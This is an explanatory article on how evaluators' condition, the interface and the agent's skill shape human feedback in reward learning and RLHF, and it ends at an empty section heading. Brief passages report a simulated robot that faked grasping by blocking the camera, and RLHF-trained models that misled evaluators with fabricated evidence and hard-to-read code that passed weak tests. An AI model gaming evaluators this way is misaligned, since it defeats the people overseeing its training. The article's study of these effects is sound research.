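# How Human, Interface and Agent States Shape Feedback in Interactive Reward Learning

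## What reward learning is, and the three states behind each judgement

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from their reactions to its behaviour. It belongs to reinforcement learning, where an agent (a robot or program that takes actions) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Usually an engineer writes the reward function, the rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but few household tasks come with a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. An engineer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple rule often produces behaviour that satisfies the rule but isn't what people wanted. Christiano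 and colleagues instead asked people to compare short videos of the agent, and used the answers to train a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour by how much people will probably want it.

The method later became a standard part of training chatbots, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) lists three kinds of training that language models now go through after learning to predict text: instruction tuning, which teaches them to answer questions in a usable format; preference tuning, where RLHF is the main method; and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Preference tuning handles style and other qualities that people recognise but find hard to quantify.

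Collecting such feedback raises the same difficulty for robots and chatbots. The reward model learns from the answers of an evaluator, the person giving the feedback. Those answers depend on what the evaluator wants, but also on how tired the evaluator is, what the screen shows, and how well the agent currently performs.

### The loop

The 2017 system ran three processes side by side:

1. The agent acts according to its current policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions. A standard learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards behaviour that the reward model scores highly.
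2. The system picks pairs of segments, which are short stretches of that behaviour, and sends them to an evaluator for comparison.
3. A training procedure fits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

The improved policy then produces new behaviour, which supplies the next pairs. Christiano and colleagues used segments lasting one to two seconds, and their contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair. Between half an hour and five hours of human time was enough for a task, because people judged less than 1% of what the agent did and the reward model scored the rest. However, an answer that misrepresents what the evaluator wants also affects the scores of much behaviour that nobody watches.

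*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) distinguishes online collection, in which evaluators judge new behaviour while the agent learns, from offline collection, in which the reward model trains on a fixed set of labelled examples. Offline collection leaves the feedback loop open because evaluators never see how their earlier answers affected the agent. Christiano and colleagues found that online feedback improved performance and kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

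### From choices to rewards

A click on one of two videos carries no number. To get from clicks to rewards, the system needs a preference model, an assumed formula linking a person's hidden reward function to the choices they make. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be the total reward of segments A and B, added up over all their steps. The probability that the evaluator prefers A is then

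$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference. It equals one half when the two rewards are equal and approaches one as A's reward increases relative to B's. If A is worth 3 to the evaluator and B is worth 2, the difference is 1. Since $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, the evaluator should pick A in about 73 of 100 such comparisons. Rewards of 103 and 102 would give the same answer because, as Lambert points out, only differences count. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

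Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gives A a probability of 0.73, the penalty is 0.31 if the evaluator picks A and 1.31 if she picks B.

The conditions under which an evaluator gives feedback can change the learned reward even when her preferences stay the same. If she picks A 73 times in 100, the procedure fits a reward difference of 1. Suppose that late in a long session she attends to only half of the comparisons and guesses the others. She now picks A about 61.5 times in 100 (half of 73, plus half of 50), and the fitted difference drops to about 0.47, less than half its former size.

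Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the better option is obvious. This assumption lowers the 0.73 above to 0.71. But the 10% stays the same from the first query to the thousandth. Other preference models include an adjustable "rationality" parameter. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) multiplies the reward by this parameter before taking the exponential, so a low value describes choices that hardly depend on reward. Separate values could describe evaluators who differ in reliability.

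In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) considered such models too simple. A Boltzmann distribution is the general form of the exponential rule, and Bradley–Terry is its two-option case. They argued that models of people who give feedback have to be personal, contextual and dynamic. That leaves open what "context" includes, and both later helped write a framework that sets it out.

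### The feedback state

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) begins with the measurement, $m$, which is anything the system records during the interaction, such as the chosen button or a sensor reading. The measurement depends on the feedback state, the conditions under which the person gives feedback. The paper divides the feedback state into a human state, an interface state and an agent state.

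The paper's running example is a household robot that arrives in a new home with general skills and has to learn its owners' preferences, such as where things go and which tools to use. Suppose one owner, Ana, wants her shelf of crystal glasses dusted without any breaking, and hardly cares how long it takes. The robot's app shows her two clips. In clip A, the robot lifts each glass, wipes beneath it and puts it back. In clip B, it sweeps a duster between the glasses, which is much quicker, but it brushes one glass, which rocks without falling. Ana notices the rocking glass and presses the button for A.

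The middle column of the table follows a diagram in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, and the right-hand column applies that diagram to Ana.

| State | What the framework lists | Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Knowledge, background and biases; knowledge of the task, the process and the agent; interaction budget | Knows that the glasses are thin crystal, has watched the robot for a month, has answered eleven queries this evening |
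| Interface | Training stage and interaction budget; visible behaviour, explanations and other information; available ways to respond | Two clips from a camera facing the shelf, the question "Which do you prefer?", two buttons, a log of clicks and times |
| Agent | Current skill and loss (its training error); uncertainty; compute budget; type and capacity of the model | Usually lifts a glass safely; its reward model is unsure about dusting; it has computing time to search for useful pairs |

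The text of the framework adds exhaustion to the human state, and mood fits there as well.

The framework sorts the parts of Ana's measurement by purpose. The button she pressed is an intrinsic measurement, because the designers put it there to obtain a judgement on particular behaviour. The time of day and the number of earlier answers are contextual measurements, which provide evidence about the feedback state but are not themselves the judgement. The four seconds she took to answer are also contextual, though they are a more ambiguous clue.

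A translation algorithm, $\phi$, then turns the raw record into a target, which is the behaviour the feedback is about, and a feedback value for that target, so that a reward model can learn from them. Ana's target is the pair of clips and her value is the relation "A is better than B", which the Bradley–Terry model later converts into a reward difference. A target can also be one placement of one glass, a whole evening's cleaning, or a feature such as the colour of a tablecloth. Translation is trivial when people give feedback with buttons, and Metz and colleagues note that most machine-learning work assumes this case. Speech needs a model to translate it, such as a classifier that sorts remarks into −1, 0 and +1. If Ana had said "Fine, but mind the crystal", that classifier might well have returned +1 and lost the warning.

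The contextual measurements get a translation too, into a context encoding $C$ such as "twelfth answer, evening". Designers can use it to train separate reward models for different contexts, or feed it to a single model as an extra input. The whole process fits on one line:

$$(m_{int}, m_{ctx} \mid fs_h, fs_I, fs_a) \xrightarrow{\;\phi\;} (\mathcal{T} \mapsto r_{fb} \mid C)$$

The left side contains the intrinsic and contextual measurements, given the human, interface and agent states. On the right side, the target $\mathcal{T}$ receives its feedback value $r_{fb}$, given the context encoding $C$. The vertical bar means "given" and expresses the formalism's main idea, that every measurement depends on conditions. The left side includes the conditions themselves, but $C$ includes only what the system recorded about them. If the app logs only the button, the states still affect Ana's answer,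 but the reward model cannot account for them.

Somebody or something chose the two clips before Ana saw them, and the framework calls the probabilities behind that choice the target distribution. A system may sample at random from the agent's behaviour, or it may search for informative pairs. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and asked about the pairs on which their predictions disagreed most, a crude method that impaired performance on some tasks. When Ana opens the app unprompted to complain about a broken glass, she chooses the target herself, from a distribution the system does not know. Her silence on other evenings may then mean that she approved or that she was out.

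### Same wishes, different answers

Now keep Ana's wishes fixed and alter the conditions.

The human state can change which clip Ana prefers. After sixty queries instead of eleven, she is tired and skips to the end of each clip. Both end with a clean shelf and every glass upright, but B gets there sooner, so she presses B. A false belief can lead her to the same choice even when she isn't tired. If she thinks the robot can sense and catch a tipping glass, the wobble in clip B looks harmless. In both cases the log contains "B is better than A", and a reward model trained on it moves towards the behaviour more likely to break her glasses.

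The interface state can produce the same record even when Ana is alert and well informed. If the camera is on the other side of the room, the robot's arm hides the glass as it rocks. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a post about the 2017 experiments, describes a similar case, in which a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators' wishes and competence were not at fault, and the researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues. Later studies choose viewpoints deliberately. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a project on assistive robots for people with paralysis, participants watched recordings from both a first-person and an overhead view.

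The response options matter as much as the pictures. If the robot chips a glass in both clips, Ana's two buttons still force her to pick a winner. A third button for "equally good" would help a little, but she still could not say that both clips are bad, a limit of comparisons that Kharyal and colleagues point out. The 2017 interface also let evaluators mark two segments as incomparable, but the system then left that pair out of its database, so the judgement contributed nothing to the reward model.

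The effect of the agent state is easiest to see with ratings. Suppose Ana rates clip B on its own, twice, on a five-point scale. In the robot's first week, when it knocks something over most evenings, she sees a glass that only rocks as progress and gives the clip a 4. A month later, when the robot usually lifts the glasses, she gives the same clip a 2. Metz and colleagues use the term "model dependency" for the way people adapt their feedback to the policy they observe. Kharyal and colleagues designed their rating method around this effect, dividing poor behaviour into fine grades early in training and merging those grades later. They cite psychological work on how people recalibrate their standards. Their design is based on the effect but does not measure how large it is in their evaluators.

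Some learning algorithms build this dependency into how they interpret feedback. According to the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the central theoretical lesson of research on interactive teaching is that human feedback is not a reward in the technical sense. Its example is COACH, an algorithm that interprets feedback as an advantage, the amount by which an action improves on what the agent would ordinarily do. On that reading, Ana's 4 and her 2 are both correct, because the rocking glass was better than the robot's usual performance in the first week and worse than its usual performance a month later. An ordinary reward model trained on both ratings could not match both, so it would predict a value somewhere in between.

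### What the framework can support

Ana is invented, and the changes in her answers illustrate a mechanism but do not show how often it operates or how strongly. The framework behind the example is conceptual and gives no figures for either. The researchers began with 18 papers on feedback in natural language and added 22 on human feedback in reinforcement learning. They discussed candidate categories among four contributors and in a session with six experts, then ran a keyword search. The final survey covered 141 papers from 2008 to 2024.

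The survey's main contribution is a classification of feedback types along nine dimensions, together with seven quality criteria. Every surveyed paper on feedback types had to fit the dimensions, but the three states did not have to meet a similar requirement. They correspond to the three parties in the interaction, which is a sensible way to divide the subject but isn't evidence that human, interface and agent conditions matter equally, or that any of them matters much in a given project. The survey calls for rigorous experiments with people of varied backgrounds in place of "gut feeling or scale alone". A follow-up, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), examines learning from several kinds of feedback at once and raises the possibility that each kind has its own biases.

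Measurements of the human side are still sparse, at least in robotics. For *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) screened 199 records and kept 20 studies in which real people trained robots and the researchers reported both the person's effects on the robot and the robot's effects on the person. These studies most often examined satisfaction and mental workload. Only one measured trust, and only one measured how safe people felt.

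### Where the states run together

The three-way division also makes the factors look more independent than they are. Expertise and fatigue both belong to the human state, and each changes the effect of the other. A glass restorer knows precisely which contact will crack a rim, but after three hours of watching clips she may miss it. If a novice in his first ten minutes sees the glass rock and presses the right button, his feedback on that clip is then more accurate than hers. A project that ranked its evaluators by credentials, or by a test taken before the session, would trust the wrong answer.

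The effect of one state also depends on the others. A slow-motion replay makes up for some of the restorer's tiredness, so the effect of fatigue depends on the interface. As the robot improves, its gross blunders disappear and its remaining faults become harder to spot, so the same person at the same screen needs more knowledge and attention. Ana's two ratings of clip B were meant to isolate the agent state, but her expectations changed too, because the robot had improved, and this affected her answer.

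Coroiu and colleagues describe this as adaptation in both directions, with the robot adjusting to the feedback and the person adjusting to the robot. Most attempts to model imperfect evaluators do not account for it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on inferring rewards from uncertain or suboptimal people assumed that their way of acting stays fixed over time. The 2024 framework has a related, acknowledged gap, since it does not cover changes over time or fully discuss mutual adaptation.

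Some conditions fit under more than one state. The framework lists the interaction budget, roughly how much more feedback the person can give, under both the human and the interface state. It lists the stage of training under the interface state, although that stage is closely related to the agent's skill. Earlier answers influence later ones, and one could attribute this to the evaluator's memory or to the order in which the app presents its queries. When Ana reads an on-screen note saying that the robot cannot feel a glass tipping, part of the interface state becomes part of her knowledge.

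The paper acknowledges that other framings may suit other uses. This one is useful to someone running a feedback collection because different people usually control the three states. Whoever recruits and schedules evaluators can change who judges and for how long. A designer can move the camera or add a button, and an engineer can decide which version of the policy produces the clips and how much computing time goes into choosing them. When Ana's answer changes from A to B, each of them can check the state they control.

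## Choosing and briefing evaluators: what they know and believe

Recruitment and instructions shape much of the human state before the first query. Four kinds of knowledge matter: knowledge of the subject, of the task's rules, of how the agent works, and of what will happen to the feedback. An evaluator can have one kind without another. For example, a surgeon may know exactly why an answer is dangerous but not whether she should mark it down for length.

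Evaluators who don't know the subject have to judge by appearance. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people rate chatbot answers, evaluators tended to treat dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. A reward model trained on such ratings could easily score an answer with ten bad references above one with two good references.

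Evaluators who aren't told the task's rules each apply their own standard. If the robot's app doesn't explain what "prefer" means, Ana may judge the clips by safety and her partner by speed. Both answer sensibly, but a single reward model trained on their answers learns a compromise that neither wants.

Evaluators with false beliefs about the agent can mistake a dangerous clip for a harmless one, as when Ana thought the robot could catch a tipping glass. With chatbots, the most important belief is usually about how often the system is right, and it changes during the work. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists tested a system that answers questions about research papers, and they adjusted their expectations throughout the session as they learned its limits. Their early and late judgements were therefore based on different beliefs about the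 system.

Evaluators who don't know what their feedback is for have to guess, and may treat a training task as a satisfaction survey. Telling them the purpose also changes their answers, though not always for the worse. No briefing helps people who cannot see the relevant part of the behaviour or who have no settled preference to report.

### Judging near the limit of competence

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people judge a language model's work before and after RLHF. In one task, the model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote Python programs for difficult coding problems.

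For the reading task, the team hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per question. Ten engineering and computer science students judged programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements. The researchers already had reliable answers from readers without a time limit and from an average of 34 tests per program.

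The reading model was trained twice, once with a reward model that imitated human judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward model that imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. Programs earned a reward if they passed the two simplest tests, a rule that approximated how the students checked code.

| Task and training reward | Wrong judgements, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
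|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

(The abstract gives increases of "24.1%" and "18.3%" in accepted errors. These are percentage points.)

Approval rose by 6 to 14 points after RLHF, while correctness hardly changed. The evaluators put in as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task and spending slightly longer on the programs. But the outputs had changed in ways that made errors harder to catch. Arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their invented evidence more convincing, and faulty programs were harder to read but passed the few tests that students wrote. When the team trained on true correctness instead, people accepted wrong outputs far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather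 than reinforcement learning itself.

Both models in the study are now outdated, since they had only about seven billion parameters and dated from 2023. Wen and colleagues also didn't vary the evaluators' skill or the time limit, so their results don't show whether a project should spend money on more skilled evaluators or on giving evaluators more time.

In the later study *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to check GPT-4's answers on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. After about 20 minutes of online research per question, they were 74% accurate, or 73% if they also had a research guide written by the model. Accepting every answer unread would have made them 75% accurate. The research also made them more confident in the model's answers, including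 the wrong ones.

Those figures are discouraging, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of feedback. An evaluator who approves everything scores 75% and gives the reward model no information about which answers are bad. Accuracy on the agent's mistakes is what counts, and people did show some discernment there. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people questioned an older model for about seven minutes per question. They moved towards its wrong answers less strongly than towards its right ones. Those who first read arguments for both sides did better on the questions the model had got wrong, although their overall accuracy was no higher.

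Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested a similar idea with a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.5. They collected 507 judgements from non-experts on topics such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic. In the main debate condition, participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate in which two copies of the model defended opposite answers. Reading a single copy's defence of one answer, which is closer to ordinary feedback collection, didn't help (51.3% before, 48.8% after). In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 reached 70.1% accuracy with debate. Showing both sides seems worth the reading time,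 though the error rate above 40% in the 2026 study is still a bad basis for training.

### When people know they are teaching an AI

Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool studied the effect of telling people what their choices are for. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

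In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) analysed the choices of 213 people who responded to proposed splits of $10. About half knew that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. They rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than the control group did, and so gave up money. A follow-up experiment with over 300 people found the same shift among participants who would never meet the AI. The sacrifice was small, because the bonuses came to a few cents.

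The pattern held in the five experiments of Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants. People who had trained an AI kept playing the new way when they came back, even after learning that their answers would no longer train anything. The researchers interpret this as a habit.

It is less clear why people change their behavior when training AI. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three more experiments, in which participants could reject unfair offers on instinct or accept them deliberately to earn more now and later. They rejected the offers, which the researchers take as a sign of intuition. Kool had already raised that possibility in *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a Washington University in St. Louis press release on the 2024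 paper, saying that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". Participants in the 2024 experiments weren't asked about their motives. The 2023 participants didn't know how the AI would learn from them, so they had to act on their own guesses.

Bargaining over a few dollars is quite different from comparing video clips, and the size of the effect in reward learning is unknown. Even so, two groups with the same wishes and the same screen may give different answers because only one knew about the training. Whether that is a distortion depends on the project's purpose. Answers meant to teach the system are a problem for a shop that wants to predict what customers will buy, but a developer asking how an assistant ought to behave may prefer them. In either case, the briefing should explain how the system will use the feedback and stay the same throughout collection.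 If it has to change, the log should include the date of the change as a contextual measurement. Because of the carry-over, it is also worth asking recruits whether they have done AI training work before.

### Why five evaluators can be worse than one

When evaluators are unreliable, projects often ask several people and take the majority answer. This works only if each person is right more than half the time.

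Take a query with one sound answer and one that looks better but contains a hidden flaw. Each evaluator spots the flaw with probability 0.4 and otherwise picks the flawed answer. A single evaluator is therefore right 40% of the time. For five independent evaluators, the majority is right if three, four or five of them spot the flaw:

$$\binom{5}{3}0.4^3\,0.6^2+\binom{5}{4}0.4^4\,0.6+0.4^5 = 0.230+0.077+0.010 \approx 0.317$$

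The majority is right about 32% of the time, and with eleven evaluators this falls to about 25%. The Marquis de Condorcet described this effect in 1785. Adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right if each voter is right more than half the time, and less likely if each is right less than half the time.

A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on many individual labels of this kind learns a reward difference of −0.41, which puts the flawed answer slightly ahead. Trained on the majority labels, which cost five times as much each, it learns −0.77, nearly double the error.

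What matters is how people behave after missing the flaw:

| After missing the flaw, an evaluator | One evaluator | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| picks the flawed answer | 40% right | 32% right |
| guesses at random | 70% right | 84% right |
| abstains | 40% right, 60% no label | 92% right, 8% no label |

A vote can correct errors that come from ignorance, but not errors that evaluators make because a wrong answer appeals to them. Common models of annotator error cover only the first kind. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, assumes that an annotator either considers a query carefully or answers at random. The 2017 system's 10% allowance for random answers works the same way. Yet in the worst condition of the 2024 RLHF study, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

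Real evaluators are not independent either. If five people from the same background miss the same flaw for the same reason, their vote is worth little more than one opinion. Carro and colleagues formed group votes from two sets of participants. Before reading a debate, individuals in the two sets were right 41.3% and 52.0% of the time, and the group votes were right 43.1% of the time. After reading it, individual accuracy rose to 57.6% and 63.0%, and the votes' accuracy rose to 62.5%. Most of the improvement came from the debate and very little from the voting. Weighting the votes by confidence raised their accuracy to 65.3%, while group discussion added nothing.

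Before paying for more evaluators, a project team can estimate how often evaluators miss hidden flaws by including queries whose flaws are already known to the team. High agreement among evaluators cannot replace this check, because evaluators who miss the same flaw also agree with each other.

### What the remedies cost

Hiring experts is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of language models on executive decisions, took more than 4,000 hours of expert work for 413 questions, or nearly ten hours per question, spread over several models and three scoring methods. Experts can also overlook important checks. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, all ten experts compared the system's output with the papers, but only one set out to check whether its citations were correct. If citations matter, the briefing needs to include that check.

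Some projects use AI judges in place of experts. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), AI judges generally agreed with medical specialists about the best system but not about the order of the rest. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, and its rankings correlated slightly negatively with the specialists' rankings. As a compromise, a few experts can guide an AI judge. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a guided judge ranked sources by quality, and its rankings had a correlation of 0.76 with those of experts. The correlations were 0.59 and 0.27 for two AI agents that wrote their own criteria without expert help. The comparison was preliminary, but it suggests that scarce experts may be more useful for setting the standard than for labelling everything themselves.

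More time helps when evaluators have evidence they can use. The correct answers in the 2024 reading task came from people who read the same passages without a time limit. The freelancers who researched surgery and Lojban also had time, but they often lacked the background to use what they found.

Reference material has a similar limit, and its source matters. Recchia and colleagues gave evaluators research guides written by the model under evaluation. Experts thought that at least some of the suggestions would lead a layperson towards the right answer whenever the model was wrong, but the guides still brought no improvement. Independent material takes more work to prepare, and reading it leaves evaluators less time to examine the behaviour itself.

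Practice with known answers requires few resources and teaches the task's rules, a more modest aim than training people to follow a particular preference model. The practice items should include recent output from the agent and convincing flaws, because obvious flaws only test whether someone is paying attention. Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators warm-up examples and checked their error rates, but the same people still did worse once the model had changed. Questions of preference may have no known answer to practise on. For these, Liu and colleagues propose checking whether annotators agree with themselves, though this would not catch annotators who are misled in the same way each time.

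An option to abstain works if people can tell when they don't know enough to judge. Carro and colleagues found some support for this: across two conditions, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0% when they kept only the judgements made with at least 85% confidence. But only 27.6% of the judgements remained, and the discarded queries may well be the hard ones, where the reward model most needs feedback. Pay can also discourage abstention. For programs, Wen and colleagues paid $2 for "unsure", the same as for a wrong answer given with 75% confidence, because they wanted to discourage noncommittal answers. A project that wants honest abstentions should pay more for them than for wrong guesses.

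Routing sends each query to somebody who knows its subject. Suppose one of the five evaluators above is a specialist who spots the flaw 90% of the time. In a majority vote with the other four, the label is right only 49% of the time, because they so often outvote her. Routing avoids this problem, but somebody has to sort the queries by subject first, and a missorted query goes to a person who may be confidently mistaken. Specialists also become bottlenecks, and how strict each one is affects all the labels in their field. Experiments that compare routed queries with queries sent to whoever is free are hard to find, so the case for routing rests mainly on calculations like the one above.

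### Questions of taste and value

Expertise does not qualify an evaluator to answer every question. The glass restorer, for instance, has no special insight into whether Ana should put up with an hour of dusting to avoid a cracked rim.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators, each of which implies a different way of choosing them. In the first, annotators extend the designers' judgement to new cases, so the best recruits are people who can predict what the designers would say. In the second, they provide evidence. Factual questions call for people with the relevant knowledge, but a representative group of community members, with no special training, is enough to establish what that community finds offensive. In the third, annotators have the authority to decide how a system should behave on behalf of the people it affects, and their decision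 carries weight because they are selected fairly and at random from that population.

For questions about community standards, a 60 to 40 split is a result in its own right, and a majority label would erase it. Coyne recommends recording the share of votes instead. Inter-annotator agreement and the designers' "gold" answers are also poor checks on quality for such questions, since a minority view isn't a mistake. Under the authority role, a majority vote may still be a fair way to settle a dispute, but for political reasons rather than accuracy.

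Many queries mix fact and value. Deciding whether a medical answer is harmful requires knowing what the dose would do and judging how much risk is acceptable. Coyne mainly recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing people and procedures for each, which amounts to routing by type of question as well as by subject. A pharmacist could check the dose, and a panel of patients could then judge whether the warning is too blunt. The panel would need the pharmacist's finding to understand the risk, and it would have to be a representative sample of patients. Hiring whoever is available on a freelancing site is cheaper, but those workers would have neither the pharmacist's knowledge nor the panel's ability to represent patients.

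## Planning sessions: fatigue, workload and mood

Even a well-chosen, clearly briefed evaluator can give different answers at the start and end of an evening. Whoever plans the sessions can influence this through session length, breaks and query order.

### Fatigue, workload and boredom

Fatigue is a loss of capacity or willingness that builds up as someone keeps working and lessens with rest. Workload is the demand a task makes on a person while they are doing it. Boredom is a lack of interest, which easy work can cause as readily as long hours. An evaluator comparing two legal arguments has a heavy workload even in the first minute, when she is still fresh. Someone comparing near-identical clips of a walking robot has a light workload but may be bored within ten minutes. Rest reduces fatigue, but it doesn't make the arguments easier to compare or the clips more interesting.

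Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland published in 1988. People complete it after a task. *Real-Time Visual Feedback to Guide Benchmark Creation* (2023), which used it to test an annotation tool, describes six subscales, each running from 0 to 100 in steps of five:

| Subscale | What the person rates |
|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking and perceiving the task took |
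| Physical demand | How much bodily activity it took |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure the pace created |
| Performance | How well they think they did |
| Effort | How hard they worked to do that well |
| Frustration | How irritated and stressed they felt, as opposed to relaxed |

In the full version, the person also goes through all 15 pairs of subscales and picks the one in each pair that mattered more. The number of times they pick a subscale, from 0 to 5, is its weight $w_i$. *BIMxAR* (2022), a test of an augmented-reality teaching tool, combines the weights with the ratings $x_i$ like this:

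$$\text{workload} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i x_i$$

Suppose an evaluator gives 70 for mental demand, 60 for effort, 50 for frustration, 40 for temporal demand, 30 for performance and 10 for physical demand, with weights falling from 5 to 0 in that order. Her weighted score is 57, while the plain average, or raw TLX, is 43. Many researchers use only the raw score. *Just Like This* (2026), an interface study, reports that the raw score correlates closely with the weighted one. *Towards Intuitive HMI for UAV Control* (2023), on drone controls, dropped the weights because people may rate against a different reference point when the nature of the task changes.

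The questionnaire has no question about fatigue. *Just Like This* added a separate question about tired arms and hands, rated from 0 to 10, and kept it out of the workload score. A project that measures fatigue needs a question like that both before and after the session.

### How tiredness can change the answers

The simplest effect of fatigue is more random errors, which shrink the reward differences the model learns. Psychologists have long documented a "vigilance decrement", a fall in alertness and accuracy during prolonged tasks. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne et al., 2026) mentions a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when 50 is typical. The effect on reward learning is mostly inferred from such work. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu et al., 2023) lists fatigue and inconsistent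 ratings as problems for future research.

A tired evaluator may also keep pressing the same button. If the app places clips on the left and right at random, this has the same effect as guessing. If the newer policy's clip is always on the left, the repeated presses look like a preference for or against that policy. The evidence for repeated answers comes from text labelling.

Reward learning research offers some evidence that people skip queries or stay silent as they tire. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam trained a game-playing agent for up to 15 minutes by pressing keys for good and bad behaviour. Among the 498 people analysed, feedback rose early and then dropped sharply. However, the agent was also improving, so they may have had less to correct.

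Relying on easy cues may be more harmful, because it can push the learned reward in a particular direction. When Ana skipped to the end of each clip, she judged the tidy shelf and missed the rocking glass. Survey researchers call this "satisficing", or settling for an answer that seems good enough. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) found that changing the layout of a labelling task changed how many tweets people marked as hate speech, but the researchers had not yet tested for fatigue. The claim that tired people rely more on easy cues in reward learning is therefore also an inference.

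Finally, people drop out, which can hide fatigue in the data. If the most tired evaluators leave halfway through, the late answers come only from people who coped well, and average accuracy may stay level even though everyone got worse. The museum visitors could leave at any time, and the researchers excluded one who quit after five minutes.

### Longer runs and falling agreement

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) examines repeated answers in detail. Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They practised on 65 tweets, then worked separately through seven batches of about 500 over roughly ten weeks.

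The three students' agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in the practice batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two. This increase was consistent for two students and weaker for the third. Runs of five or more became more common from the fifth batch, when agreement fell most steeply. The researchers interpret the runs as "autopilot" labelling.

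But run length also depends on the mix of labels. If an annotator uses label $i$ for a share $p_i$ of the items, and the items come in random order, the expected average run is about

$$\frac{1}{1-\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The finished dataset is 43% neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, which would give an average run of 1.62 identical labels even without autopilot. A batch with 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive tweets would give 1.85. A change in the mix of tweets could therefore produce an increase as large as the one in the study. A project can check for this by shuffling each annotator's labels within a batch many times and comparing the real run lengths with the shuffled ones.

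Agreement also varied with timing. It was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Later batches were much more spread out in time, and the researchers suggest university tests and deadlines as a plausible reason. The students sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under nine, but most of that happened before agreement fell, so speed was a poor indicator of the decline.

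Fatigue, exam pressure, boredom, half-forgotten rules and habits formed through practice are all possible explanations for the decline in agreement, and the study cannot separate them. It also involved only three people, and sorting tweets differs from judging an agent. The results are still a good reason to monitor agreement batch by batch, since most of the decline was not visible in the overall figure of 0.76.

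### How demanding each kind of feedback is

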